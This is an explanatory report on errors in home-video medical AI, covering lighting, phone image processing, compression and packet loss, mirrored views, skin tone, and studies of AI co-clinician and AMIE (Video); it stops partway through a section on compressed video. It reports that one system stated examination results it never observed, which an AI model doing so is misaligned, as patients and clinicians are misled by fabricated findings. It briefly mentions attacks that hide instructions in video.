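# Medical AI on home video calls: how lighting, cameras, connections and mirrored views cause errors, and what must be tested before deployment

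## Video consultations with an AI, and the path from the patient's room to a finding

A video consultation is a medical appointment over a video call. The patient is at home, using a phone, tablet or laptop, while a clinician asks questions, looks, listens and sometimes guides the patient through parts of a physical examination. In a live AI video consultation, an AI system takes the clinician's place. It receives live video and audio of the patient, replies aloud, and works towards a diagnosis and a plan. It runs on a multimodal model, which takes in images or video, and sound, as well as text.

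Two research systems from Google can do this. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) introduced AI co-clinician in May. In August, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presented AMIE (Video), a video version of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, which previously worked through text chat. In both studies, the people on camera were patient actors, who play scripted patients.

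In a text chat, the patient decides what to mention. Shah and colleagues give the example of a patient with a flare-up of chronic lung disease who never mentions being badly short of breath, which a doctor would easily notice on a video call. Laboured breathing is a sign, meaning something about the patient's body or behaviour that a clinician can observe. A finding is what the clinician or the AI then states about that sign. On a home call, a good deal of equipment lies between the sign and the finding, and a fault in any of it can make the finding wrong.

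### A guided shoulder examination

One case in the AI co-clinician study is a 32-year-old construction worker who has had pain in his right upper back and shoulder for two weeks, since lifting heavy plywood. In the script, he first complains vaguely of back pain. He has a tear in the supraspinatus, one of the rotator cuff muscles that lift and steady the arm, and the "empty can" test is the way to detect it. The patient holds the arm out at about shoulder height and slightly forward, thumb down as if pouring out a can, and pushes upward against resistance. Pain or weakness suggests a problem with the supraspinatus.

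In a clinic, the doctor provides the resistance by hand. The sample dialogue for this case has the patient hold something light, such as a water bottle, and imagine the rest of the resistance. AI co-clinician talked a patient actor through the test and brought out the pain and weakness. This is a real achievement for a system that can't touch the patient, though the actor was a hospital doctor in training who knew what the test was for. Nagda and colleagues classified signs by how well video can show them, and rated active shoulder movement as fairly easy to judge and strength testing as less so. The examination is therefore near the limit of what a video call can support even when the picture is good.

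To judge the arm lift, the system needs to see which arm the patient raises, how high it goes, which way the thumb points, whether the arm sinks under the load and whether the patient winces.

### From light to words

The table follows the picture through its stages.

| Stage | What happens there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light in the room | Light from lamps and windows reflects off the patient towards the camera. | A dim lamp hides detail, a coloured one tints the skin, and a window behind the patient leaves the face in shadow. |
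| Lens and sensor | The lens focuses the light, and the sensor turns it into numbers for each point of the picture. | A greasy lens blurs everything, and in dim light the sensor adds speckle or a long exposure smears a moving arm. |
| The phone's image processing | Software adjusts brightness and colour, removes speckle and sharpens edges. | The same corrections can smooth away a faint rash, change its colour or, with some settings, flip the picture left to right. |
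| Compression | An encoder shrinks the video by dropping detail and sending mainly what changes from one picture to the next. | At a low bitrate (the amount of data a second that carries the video), fine texture and small movements disappear. |
| Network | The data travel in small packets over the home connection and the internet. | Some packets arrive too late to use or never arrive, which engineers measure as packet loss. |
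| Decoding | Software at the other end rebuilds the pictures from the packets that came through. | Where data are missing, it may repeat the last good picture or leave smeared blocks. |
| Frame sampling | The system selects which of the video's still pictures the model receives, and how many a second. | A brief event, such as the moment the arm gives way, can fall between two selected pictures. |
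| Model | The multimodal model interprets the pictures and sound in the light of the conversation so far. | It can misread a perfectly clear picture, for instance by taking one part of the body for another. |
| Stated finding | The system puts its conclusion into words. | The wording can be firmer than the evidence, or describe a result that nobody observed. |

Sound processing can also cause errors. Call software often suppresses background noise to make speech clearer, and it may remove a faint wheeze because the wheeze can resemble that noise.

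The stages also affect one another. Speckle from a dim room is hard to compress because it varies from point to point and from frame to frame, so at a given bitrate the encoder has less data left for the image of the patient. A weak connection makes this worse, since most call software then lowers the bitrate. Poor lighting and poor wifi together may therefore degrade the picture more than either fault alone would suggest, and a test that varies one fault at a time will miss this.

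The errors in the last two rows can occur without any fault in the picture. Shah and colleagues report a pancreatitis case in which the actor gestured to the area around the navel, and the system mistook this for the upper abdomen and based its later questions on that mistake. They also saw the system state examination results that fitted the case but that it had never observed, which they call contextual completion. A wrong finding on a home call therefore does not prove that the camera was at fault. To show that degradation (any loss or distortion of picture or sound between patient and model) caused the error, a tester has to present the same sign under good conditions as well and see whether the finding changes.

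### Two published designs

The steps in the model stage depend on how the developer has divided the work. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that careful reasoning takes time, but pauses in conversation reduce the patient's trust. Both Google systems address this by splitting the work among agents, which are separate components that each run a model for a different task.

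AI co-clinician has two parts, the Talker and the Clinical Planner. The Talker converses with the patient and picks up immediate cues such as breathing effort or distress. The Planner tracks the symptoms so far, the diagnoses still possible and the questions or examinations outstanding, and sends the Talker guidance. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire abnormally fast. Once the patient confirmed seeing double, the Planner added a goal of visual inspection, and the Talker stopped its questions and began examining the eyes. The Planner then kept the goal of an eye-movement examination over several exchanges, so that the Talker could take the patient through one direction of gaze at a time. In the developers' own account, the Planner mainly steers the consultation, whereas The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4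 in blind doctor tests* presents it mainly as a guard that keeps the Talker within safe clinical limits. The Planner does not catch every error, and in a myasthenia examination the system told the actor to "follow my finger" although it has no finger.

AMIE (Video) keeps the Talker and the Planner and adds a Perception Agent. The Talker waits for a pause after the patient has spoken, then composes a reply from the whole dialogue, the other two agents' latest notes, and only the last five seconds of video, which keeps replies fast. The Planner holds a list of "milestones", such as having the patient show how far the shoulder moves, and runs its deep reasoning at most once for every ten seconds of dialogue. The Perception Agent watches a longer stretch of video and keeps a cumulative list of what it has seen and heard, so the system can still use a dry cough from the first minute long after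 it has dropped out of the Talker's five-second window.

The three agents in AMIE (Video) work in parallel, so the Talker does not wait for the other two. In simulated conversations, Nagda and colleagues measured an average delay of 2.6 seconds per turn, compared with 21.4 seconds for the earlier system's arrangement, in which planning came first. In automated tests on short clips, adding the Perception Agent raised the average score from 42% for the Talker alone to 58%.

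Neither study set out to measure how these designs behave when the picture is bad, but their construction has some consequences. If the video freezes for five seconds, the Talker has no fresh view of the patient when it replies. An observation already on the Perception Agent's list can fill that gap, a clear advantage over a system with only a short window. But the list can also preserve a mistake, such as a flush that came from a red lampshade. It would stay there beside the genuine cough, and later reasoning could draw on both.

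Nagda and colleagues note that the Talker responds to pauses in speech, so video of a patient doing a movement wrongly can't trigger an interruption. A doctor would say "hold on, I can't see your elbow" halfway through the empty can test, but AMIE (Video) has to wait until its next turn, when the patient may have already lowered the arm.

### The "uncalibrated" home

Shah and colleagues list the home among the technical challenges for such systems. They call telehealth settings "uncalibrated" because cameras, lighting, connections and patients' behaviour vary so much. They also call reliable handling of low light and mirrored views (images flipped left to right) a "foundational hurdle" for safe deployment.

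Calibrating an instrument means checking it against a known standard. A medical photographer can fix the lamps and the camera distance, or include a card of known colours in the picture so that software can measure the colour of the light and largely correct for it. In an uncalibrated environment, nobody has standardised the light, the camera, the connection or the camera position, and the system has no measurements of them.

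Few would dispute that homes vary in this way, but it is much less clear whether the variation causes enough wrong findings to hold up deployment. The study that used the phrase "foundational hurdle" could not settle this. Its sessions ran on laptops in quiet surroundings, and the investigators reviewed the recordings for sound and picture quality but did not dim the lights or flip the picture in any of the four arms. The phrase is the judgement of people who built such a system and watched it at work, so it deserves weight, but they gave no error rate with it.

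The middle category of the taxonomy in the AMIE (Video) study covers signs that a clinician may be able to assess only with favourable lighting, camera position, sound or help from the patient. For these signs, Nagda and colleagues want the system to state its uncertainty when the signal is limited. How well paleness, sweating and changes of skin colour show on video depends on the lighting and the patient's skin tone, while detecting subtle breathing effort depends more on framing and sound. A kitchen with one weak bulb might be good enough for assessing the construction worker's shoulder but useless for a rash on his arm, so it makes little sense to pass or fail a room without saying which sign the system must judge.

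### Three kinds of degradation

Shah and colleagues give low light and mirrored views as examples of environmental "noise". This is a loose use of the engineering term, which matters because the two faults need quite different remedies.

Noise in the strict sense is random degradation, which changes from one picture to the next. Suppose a system measures the redness of a patch of skin in a series of pictures. Write each reading as

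xᵢ = s + b + eᵢ

where s is the true redness, b is an error that stays the same in every picture, and eᵢ is an error that varies at random around zero. Averaging n readings leaves s and b as they were and shrinks the typical size of the random part by a factor of √n, provided that the random errors in different pictures are independent. Twenty-five pictures cut it to a fifth. More light helps as well, and so does training the model on speckled pictures.

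The constant error b is systematic degradation, such as a colour cast from a warm lamp. Averaging does not reduce it. Although a flip is not a quantity that can be subtracted from a reading, averaging does not correct it either, because a thousand pictures from a mirrored view all show the construction worker's injury on the left. Correcting these errors requires information from outside the disputed part of the picture. A sheet of white paper beside the skin gives a rough idea of the colour of the light, and the patient can say which arm hurts.

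If the video has frozen, or the elbow is outside the frame, information about the sign is missing and cannot be recovered from the data. Software can fill the gap with something plausible, but that is a guess based on patients in general, not an observation of this one. The system should instead ask the patient to improve the conditions and show the sign again (recapture), or decline to state a finding because the evidence is insufficient (abstention).

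Real faults often combine the three. A dim room produces random noise, which appears as speckle, and when the phone's software removes the speckle, it also removes the fine texture of the skin. Averaging the pictures that reach the model can't restore this texture, because it is missing from all of them. The order of the stages therefore limits what a developer can repair at the receiving end.

The three also differ in how noticeable they are on screen. Speckle is easy to spot, but a mirrored view can be sharp, and a frozen picture of someone with a tremor shows a person sitting still. A developer who checks only for blur and darkness would miss the last two.

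Deliberate attacks are a separate subject. An attacker who doctors the video or hides instructions in it looks for the most harmful change, so defenders have to plan for the worst change anyone could find. Lamps, lenses and routers cause accidental faults, which follow patterns that a developer can measure in ordinary homes and reproduce in a test. How often each fault occurs matters as much as how much damage it does.

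## Poor lighting and consumer cameras

A camera sensor works by counting photons, the particles that make up light. Each point of the sensor, or pixel, collects the photons that land on it during the exposure, and the phone turns the count into a brightness. Photons arrive at random, so even a steady lamp and a motionless patient give slightly different counts from one picture to the next. When a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average count divided by this variation, is therefore

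N / √N = √N

Suppose a well-lit patch of skin sends 10,000 photons to each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is 100, so the noise is 1% of the brightness. With a tenth of the light, the pixel collects 1,000 photons and the ratio falls by a factor of √10, to about 32. The noise is now about 3% of the brightness. If a rash is 3% darker than the skin around it, that difference would be three times the noise in the bright room but only about equal to it in the dim one.

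That applies to a single pixel. Averaging over a rash that covers 100 pixels cuts the noise tenfold, so a broad, faint patch can stay visible in a dim picture where an equally faint pinpoint spot is lost. In very dim rooms, the signal-to-noise ratio falls faster than the square root of the light level, because the sensor's electronics add noise that does not shrink with the light.

### Exposure, gain and backlighting

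Camera software can brighten a dim picture with a longer exposure. Going from 1/120 to 1/15 of a second collects eight times as much light, which brings the 1,000 photons back up to 8,000 and the ratio to 89. This nearly cancels the loss, as long as the patient keeps still. A hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 0.4 cm during the short exposure and 3.3 cm during the long one. In the construction worker's "empty can" test, a 3.3 cm smear is wider than his thumb, so a picture taken in mid-lift can't show which way the thumb points. The longer exposure also limits the camera to at most 15 pictures a second. If he holds his arm still at shoulder height, the smear disappears and the picture of the arm's position is usable, even in the dim room. Holding still can't prevent blur at the moment the arm sinks, because the sinking is a movement.

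The software can also raise the gain, which multiplies the sensor's readings. This amplifies the noise as much as the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A dim kitchen can therefore look well lit on screen, and average brightness is a poor guide to how much detail the picture holds.

A sensor can record only a limited range of brightness, called its dynamic range, and the contrast between a patient's face and a window behind them can easily exceed it. If the window is 100 times brighter than the shaded face and the camera sets its exposure for the window, the face gets 1% of the full scale. Ordinary video has 256 levels of brightness for each colour, so on a linear scale the whole face would occupy only the lowest two or three. Phones use a curved scale that gives more levels to the shadows and puts the face near level 30, but this does not increase the amount of light captured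 from the face. If the camera sets its exposure for the face instead, the window turns solid white, and glare may hide the edge of a raised hand.

Focus and distance limit detail even in good light. Many front cameras have a fixed focus, set for a face at arm's length, so a patient who holds a mole close to the lens gets a larger but blurred picture of it. Farther away, the mole is sharp but small. If a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers 60 cm of the patient, a 5 mm mole spans about 11 pixels, which is enough to show a dark spot but hardly enough to show whether its border is ragged. A slow connection can reduce the resolution further.

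### Why colour is ambiguous

For each of the three colour channels (red, green and blue), what a pixel records is roughly

recorded value = light from the lamp × share the skin reflects

For each color, a camera records only the product of the light falling on the skin and the fraction the skin reflects. Bilirubin, the pigment that turns the skin yellow in jaundice, absorbs blue light. If it cuts the skin's reflection of blue by 20%, the camera records the same blue value as it would for healthy skin under a lamp that gives off 20% less blue, so no calculation on the skin pixels alone can tell the two cases apart.

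Automatic white balance corrects a phone's image for the colour of the lamp. A simple version assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey, and scales the channels until they do. If a jaundiced forearm fills the frame, with average values of 180 for red, 150 for green and 90 for blue, the method multiplies red by 0.78, green by 0.93 and blue by 1.56. All three then average 140, and the yellow disappears. Phones use more careful methods, and a wider view that includes a white wall helps them, but a yellow tint could still come from either the skin or the lamp. Warm lamps also give off little blue light, so white balance has to boost a weak blue channel, where jaundice mainly shows, and this amplifies its noise too.

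*General data protection regulation*, a proposal on forensic photography, warns that automatic white balance can leave troublesome colour errors, and advises using a single source of light. When a window lights one side of a face and a lamp lights the other, the two sides have different colour casts, and one correction for the whole picture can't fix both. However, *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* describes earlier work that got reliable measurements of skin tone from phones, although accuracy varied considerably with the surroundings and the phone's settings.

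### What phone software does to the skin

After adjusting white balance, cameras process the picture further to make it look pleasant. In 2026, researchers at Bangor University wrote that automatic processing and compression on smartphones shift colours and remove fine detail that doctors need, partly because manufacturers design phones to take attractive photos rather than medically accurate ones. Their article is based on *How a lack of visual fidelity in patient-generated images risks compromising care* (Payne, Woywodt and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet Primary Care*. The table shows how such processing can affect five signs.

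| Sign | Possible effect of the phone's software |
|---|---|
| Pallor (paleness, for example from anaemia) | Automatic exposure evens out the brightness of faces, and a flattering filter adds warmth, so the patient looks less pale. |
| Jaundice | White balance removes part of the yellow, or leaves a lamp's yellow on healthy skin. |
| Cyanosis (the blue tinge of low blood oxygen) | A correction that warms the whole face moves bluish lips towards pink. |
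| Redness | Filters that even out the skin flatten a mild rash, while a boost to colour strength exaggerates it. |
| Skin texture | Noise removal and smoothing erase fine lines, scaling and pinpoint spots, and sharpening can give a diffuse rash a crisp border. |

Noise removal smooths out texture because it blends each pixel with its neighbours, treating isolated differences as speckle. At 21 pixels to the centimetre, a bleeding spot 1 mm across is about two pixels wide and hard to distinguish from speckle. *Beyond Blur* (2026) uses the visibility of the skin's fine surface pattern as a marker of a usable photograph, and heavy smoothing removes that pattern first. Many phones also blend successive frames, which suppresses small changes over time.

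Newer filters also redraw parts of the face. ICT&health's *When smartphone images misrepresent clinical truth* (2026), a trade-press summary of the research, warns that they can soften a bruise or reduce an asymmetry, often without the patient knowing that the filter is on. An uneven face can be a sign of stroke, so these filters could hide more than skin problems. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, a state health agency in New South Wales, Australia, says that call software that blurs or replaces the background sometimes misjudges where the person ends, and that how badly it does so may depend on clothing, glasses and skin tone. The construction worker's forearm could lose its outline this way while he holds up the water bottle.

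The Bangor researchers count the doctor's own screen among the causes of distortion. An AI model avoids that source of error because it receives the picture as numerical data, but any distortion introduced by the patient's phone still affects it.

Most of the errors in the table make the patient look healthier, so the picture would not prompt a closer look. All of them are plausible, but their size is largely unknown. The Bangor article gives no error rates, and ICT&health notes that researchers have yet to measure how phone processing affects the visibility of particular signs.

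### Measured effects on skin images

The best evidence that ordinary phone photographs are good enough comes from *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025). They tested a skin-diagnosis model, which takes up to six photographs and 25 items of background information, on 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Dermatologists did better on the patients' photographs (87% against 79%), which suggests those photographs weren't badly degraded. Rikhye and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of skin conditions in the two groups. When they resampled both groups to match the mix in the model's training data, the model scored 84% on clinicians' photographs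 and 79% on patients'. Worse photographs may account for some of that five-point gap, but the study can't be used to measure how much because it didn't compare photographs of the same rash under different lighting.

Rikhye and colleagues also excluded the cases most relevant here: the 12 that the dermatologists judged undiagnosable, for reasons that included poor image quality, and the few with screenshots from video visits. Only ten of the patient-photographed cases with a recorded skin type came from people with the two darkest types.

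Patients can take good photographs of their skin when they try, but the images on a home video call are probably worse. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, 71 of 100 people with eczema had a photograph of it on their phones. Sixty of these photographs were of good quality and six were bad, and the assessors found 61 useful. Over half of the patients had taken them solely to show a doctor, and someone who photographs a rash can try several times and keep the best picture. A video call shows the rash in whatever light the room has at that moment.

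Changing the camera affects fine judgements much more than coarse ones. *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades* compared pictures from a DSLR (a large camera with interchangeable lenses), a tablet and a phone. The models gave the exact grade of forehead pigmentation for 58.7% of the DSLR pictures, 55.2% of the tablet pictures and 50.5% of the phone pictures. For most facial signs, more than 84% of their grades on both mobile devices were still within one grade of the correct one. On phone pictures, their count of pigmented spots still had a correlation of 0.88 with the instrument's measurement (1 would be a perfect match). For cheek pore visibility, the correlation fell from 0.79 on the DSLR to 0.51 on the phone.

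Blur probably worsens performance for a similar reason. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites non-medical evidence that vision models rely heavily on texture, which blur removes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, describes a study in which blur and changes in brightness lowered the accuracy and sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of skin-cancer models.

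Bad pictures do not explain every error, because some skin lesions are hard to tell apart even in controlled light. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examined images from dermatoscopes, which are magnifiers with built-in lamps, and picked out those that neural networks consistently misclassified. Dermatologists struggled with the same images. Their agreement with the correct labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.61 for ordinary images and 0.08 for the difficult ones. Poor image quality explained only part of this difficulty.

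The same caution applies to *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025), which collected phone pictures of skin lesions during routine consultations. In preliminary tests, models trained on public image collections failed on the new pictures. But the new pictures differed from the public ones in skin tone, device and quality, and any of these differences could have caused the failure.

### The pulse as a test of light and skin tone

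Researchers have studied the effects of light and skin tone far more directly in pulse measurement. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* explains that each heartbeat pumps blood into the skin and changes its colour too slightly for the eye to notice. In remote photoplethysmography, software averages the colour of the face in each video frame and looks for a regular rhythm. This requires specialised programs, so the error rates don't carry over to the multimodal models in AI co-clinician or AMIE (Video). But the pulse is a good gauge of how much a camera still picks up, because each reading can be checked against a finger sensor or an electrocardiogram, while a faint rash has no equally reliable reference.

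Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a phone to film 33 people under four kinds of light for *MMPD*, an early benchmark. Participants had skin types 3 to 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (palest) to 6 (darkest). One neural network's average heart rate error varied little under lamps: 8.0 beats a minute with an LED at low brightness, 7.8 with an LED at high brightness and 7.4 with an incandescent bulb. In natural light, the brightest of the four, it was 11.0. Skin tone made a much larger difference, with an error of 3.1 beats for type 3 and 15.4 for type 6.

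The network was trained on videos of people with skin types 2 and 3, which must explain some of that gap but can't explain all of it. Tang and colleagues also tested POS, a method that uses a fixed formula and no training data, and its error roughly doubled as well, from 5.8 beats for type 3 to 11.2 for type 6. But each group was small, with 33 people spread over four skin types, and POS did worst on type 5, not type 6.

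#### How dim is too dim

Two later studies looked at light levels, measured in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. In *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates*, Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 people at 830 lux and at 140 lux, roughly the level of a modestly lit living room. If nothing else changes, this drop in light cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2.4. Yet six of the eight methods they tested showed no significant difference, and the other two did very slightly better in the dimmer light. A faster pulse, common in patients who are ill or anxious, caused more trouble. Five of the eight methods did worse when it rose above 80 beats a minute.

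Li, Elgendi and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting effects on optimal facial regions for remote heart rate measurement*, tested much dimmer light, from 100 lux down to 6.3. At 25 lux and above, the best parts of the face gave typical errors below 5 beats a minute. At 6.3 lux, only two of the 15 regions compared, one between the eyebrows and one on the right cheek, had typical errors below 10. The two studies are consistent if performance is flat across ordinary room light and drops steeply somewhere below about 25 lux. The exact point will depend on the camera. Acharya and colleagues used a DSLR, and they note that its larger sensor works better in dim light than a phone's or a webcam's.

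Li and colleagues also ran their methods on Tang and colleagues' phone videos. With the best combination of facial regions, about 97% of readings from the controlled LED videos were within 5 beats of the true value, compared with about 47% from the phone videos. Poor lighting may account for only part of this difference, because the phone videos also included talking, walking and people with darker skin.

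In Tang and colleagues' videos, the methods performed worst in natural light, although it was the brightest. Acharya and colleagues tested eight methods on an older set of recordings, and four did worse in natural light than under studio lamps. Uncontrolled light may therefore matter more than low light. A passing cloud, or a patient turning towards the window, changes the brightness of a cheek far more than a heartbeat does.

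The Bangor researchers tell patients to use daylight if possible, while the NSW agency tells clinicians to prefer artificial light for their own video calls. The better choice depends partly on the task. Daylight suits a photograph of a rash because it contains all the colours, while a steady lamp suits any measurement that depends on small changes over time.

Brightening a dark video does not recover a pulse signal lost in recording. Suppose the pulse changes the brightness of a cheek by 0.5%. On a 256-level brightness scale, this is a change of 0.8 levels if the cheek is at level 160, but only 0.1 levels if it is at level 20, and most of that smaller change disappears when the camera rounds to whole numbers. Multiplying the dark picture's values by eight restores the brightness but not what the rounding removed. *Weighted Combination and Singular Spectrum Analysis Based Remote Photoplethysmography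 Pulse Extraction* (2025) analysed this rounding noise and found that enhancing dim frames does not amplify the pulse signal, although removing the noise components did improve the readings.

#### Why dim light affects dark skin more

Some of the light that reaches the camera has bounced off the surface of the skin and carries no pulse. Call this S. The rest, D, has entered the skin, met the blood vessels and come back out. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs part of D and leaves S much as it was. The pulse signal is proportional to D, while the photon noise depends on all the light, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

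D / √(S + D)

In a made-up example, S is 1,000 photons, and D is 9,000 for light skin and 3,000 for dark skin. The ratio is 90 for light skin and 47 for dark skin. With a tenth of the light, both ratios fall by the same proportion, to 28 and 15. If the software needs a ratio of 20 to find the pulse, it could read both people in the bright room but only the lighter-skinned person in the dim one. More light would lift both above the threshold again without closing the gap between them. *A Programmable Gain Calibration Method to Mitigate Skin Tone Bias* draws a similar conclusion from published studies, that better lighting helps but may not fully remove the differences by skin tone.

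The largest set of measurements comes from Google. For *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025) took eight-second face videos in a laboratory, and then on participants' own phones whenever they unlocked them. The software discarded low-confidence readings, keeping 78% of those from the laboratory and 43% of those from everyday life. In everyday life, it kept 58% of readings for the group with the lightest skin, 45% for the middle group and 25% for the darkest. Among the readings it kept, the average error per person was 5.0%, 5.1% and 7.8% respectively, all within the 10% target the researchers had set in advance.

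The accuracy was acceptable for everyone, but the people with the darkest skin got a reading less than half as often as those with the lightest. Giving no reading is much safer than giving a wrong one, but a developer who reports only the error of accepted readings would hide most of the difference between the groups. Liao and colleagues caution that the groups may also have differed in their phones, lighting or how much they moved. Nobody had asked the participants to keep still, so a patient on a call would probably do better than 43%.

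Light and skin tone did interact in the laboratory, where the researchers controlled the lamps. The error was highest under incandescent light for the group with the darkest skin. Liao and colleagues think this may be because incandescent bulbs give off little green light, which blood absorbs best and which therefore shows the pulse most clearly.

Few validation studies cover dark skin and dim light together. Acharya and colleagues' participants all had skin types 1 to 3. *Clinical Validation of rPPG-Enabled Contactless Pulse Rate Monitoring Software in Cardiovascular Disease* tested its software on heart patients, a more relevant group than healthy volunteers, but only at about 100 to 500 lux and only on skin types 3 and 4. Anyone claiming that such software works has to report the range of light levels and skin tones it was tested on.

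### Which signs survive

A cough or slurred speech reaches the microphone whatever the lighting. Among visible signs, the large, slow and high-contrast ones should stay easiest to see, such as posture, the way someone walks, or how high the construction worker can lift his arm. This is a fairly safe inference from optics, though none of the studies above filmed a shoulder examination in the dark. The arm covers thousands of pixels and its outline doesn't depend on accurate colour, so speckle hardly affects it. Backlighting or a sleeve the same colour as the wall can still obscure the outline.

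Blur is more likely to hide fast, small movements. A hand that trembles five times a second completes a third of a cycle during a 1/15-second exposure, so each frame shows a smear instead of the hand's position. Baseline performance on tremors is also low, with AMIE (Video) scoring only 24% in Nagda and colleagues' automated tests.

The measurements better support counting and locating spots on the skin than judging their texture. Nagda and colleagues report that the system scored 75% on skin-related clips in the same automated tests. They left skin cases out of the study with patient actors, so the system's favourable ratings in that study don't cover rashes.

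The evidence is weakest for pallor, jaundice and cyanosis, where a miss could be serious. Good pulse readings do not show that a system can judge whether someone looks yellow. The pulse studies show that cameras can detect far smaller changes in skin colour than these, but a pulse reading compares each picture with the one before, so a constant colour cast largely cancels out. Detecting jaundice requires the absolute colour, so the whole cast affects the result. A simple check is to ask the patient, who has seen the same skin in many other lights. ICT&health suggests the question "Does this look like your usual skin colour?", which a patient can answer by looking at the arm directly, not on the screen.

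## Unstable connections and video compression

Even sharp, well-lit video has to be heavily compressed before it leaves the home. Uncompressed video at 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel and 30 pictures a second, takes about 660 megabits per second (Mbps). A video call might send 1.5 Mbps, so the encoder has to reduce the data by more than 99%.

Most of the saving in data comes from predicting pictures from earlier ones. The encoder occasionally sends a key frame, a complete picture that the receiver can decode without any other picture. The pictures in between are predicted frames. For each small block of a predicted frame, the encoder finds a similar block in an earlier picture and sends only how far the block has moved and how it differs from the copy. A moving hand therefore takes far more data to send than the wall behind the patient, which takes almost none.

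The encoder then describes the differences as a mixture of patterns, from broad shading to fine stripes, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose the scaling on a rash appears as a fine pattern with a strength of 6. With a step of 8, the encoder rounds 0.75 up to 1 and the receiver restores a strength of 8, which is close enough. With a step of 16, it rounds 0.375 down to 0 and the scaling disappears. Call software also usually sends colour at half the width and height of the brightness picture. People on ordinary calls rarely notice these losses, but a mild rash may be visible only as faint detail of this kind.

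### What a call does when the connection weakens

The patient's video travels over the uplink, the sending direction of the connection, which is usually slower than the receiving direction. *Artic* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which 5G networks carried roughly five to six times as much data to the phone as from it. A connection that plays films smoothly can therefore still send a poor picture of the patient.

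Call software estimates the capacity of the connection from delays and losses, and tries to keep the bitrate just below it. When the estimate falls, the encoder uses larger rounding steps, and then a lower resolution or frame rate. But the software takes time to detect a drop. If the phone is sending 2.5 Mbps when the capacity falls to 1 Mbps, and the software doesn't react for one second, 1.5 million bits build up in a queue and take another 1.5 seconds to clear. When Wu and colleagues took a phone into a lift, the capacity fell from 5 Mbps to 1.23 Mbps within 1.5 seconds. The software took about 1.2 seconds to adapt, and the delay of some pictures reached 1.4 seconds. A patient who carries the phone away from the router to lie down on a bed may cause a milder version of this delay.

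To see what lower resolution means clinically, suppose the picture spans 60 cm of a patient with a round lesion 6 mm across.

| Picture width in pixels | Pixels across the lesion | Pixels covering the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 13 | about 130 |
| 640 | 6 | about 30 |
| 320 | 3 | about 8 |

Moving the camera closer, until the picture spans 15 cm, brings the lesion back to 13 pixels across even at the lowest resolution. This uses no extra data, but the camera must be able to focus at that distance. Sending more pixels doesn't always help. *Chat with AI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI video systems of the time shrank each picture to at most 602,112 pixels before the model processed it. A widescreen picture of that size is about 1,035 pixels wide, so the lesion would cover only 10 pixels across even if the phone had sent full HD.

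A lower frame rate does more harm to brief movements, such as the moment when the construction worker's arm gives way.

#### Lost and late packets

Video packets hold about 1,400 bytes each. At 1.5 Mbps and 30 pictures a second, an average picture takes up 6,250 bytes, or five packets. If each packet has an independent probability p of getting lost, a picture of k packets arrives complete with probability

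(1 − p)ᵏ

With 2% packet loss, a picture of five packets arrives complete 90% of the time. A key frame might be ten times as large, needing 45 packets, and arrive complete only 40% of the time. The receiver can request the missing packets again, which takes at least one more round trip, or carry on without them. If it carries on, every later frame that copies from the damaged block is damaged too. This causes the smeared blocks, unless the software freezes the picture instead. A new key frame repairs all the damage, but it is the largest kind of frame to send over a connection that is already failing.

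The models that Wu and colleagues describe in *Chat with AI* took in at most two pictures a second, far fewer than the phone sent, so an AI receiver can also skip a damaged picture and use the one before it. If half of all pictures arrive complete and the model can choose among five, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. This assumes that losses are independent, but wifi interference often destroys a run of packets. Predicted frames also depend on one another, so five in a row can fail together.

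The packets that do arrive come at uneven intervals, an effect called jitter. A jitter buffer holds them briefly to keep playback even. If playback runs 100 milliseconds behind the sender, a packet that takes 120 milliseconds is too late to use. A 200-millisecond buffer would leave time for that packet to arrive, but it would delay all the others too. A model doesn't need smooth playback, but it may miscount the patient's breaths if it isn't given the time the camera took each picture.

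#### Why sound comes first

When bandwidth runs short, call software generally protects the sound. This takes little bandwidth, because speech typically uses 32 kbps (*Sema*, 2026), or about 2% of a 1.5 Mbps call. *The Model in the Middle* (Liu, Li and Qiu, 2026) recommends a similar order of priority for conversations with AI. It classes sound as urgent and irreplaceable, and video as less urgent because a newer picture can replace a lost one.

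That suits the part of a consultation when the patient answers questions, and it suits looking at a rash, which looks the same a second later. It doesn't suit the "empty can" test, because a later picture can't show the moment when the arm gave way. A medical system would do better to change its priorities when it moves from questions to an examination.

### How well models read compressed video

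Compression appears almost harmless in general tests of video understanding. In *Chat with AI*, Wu and colleagues re-encoded the videos of one such test, StreamingBench, at 200 kbps. Only 8% of the questions were answered correctly at high bitrate but incorrectly at 200 kbps. Most of the others needed only a rough view. For example, a model can tell from a blurred picture that a football player is covering his mouth, but it can't count the spectators behind him.

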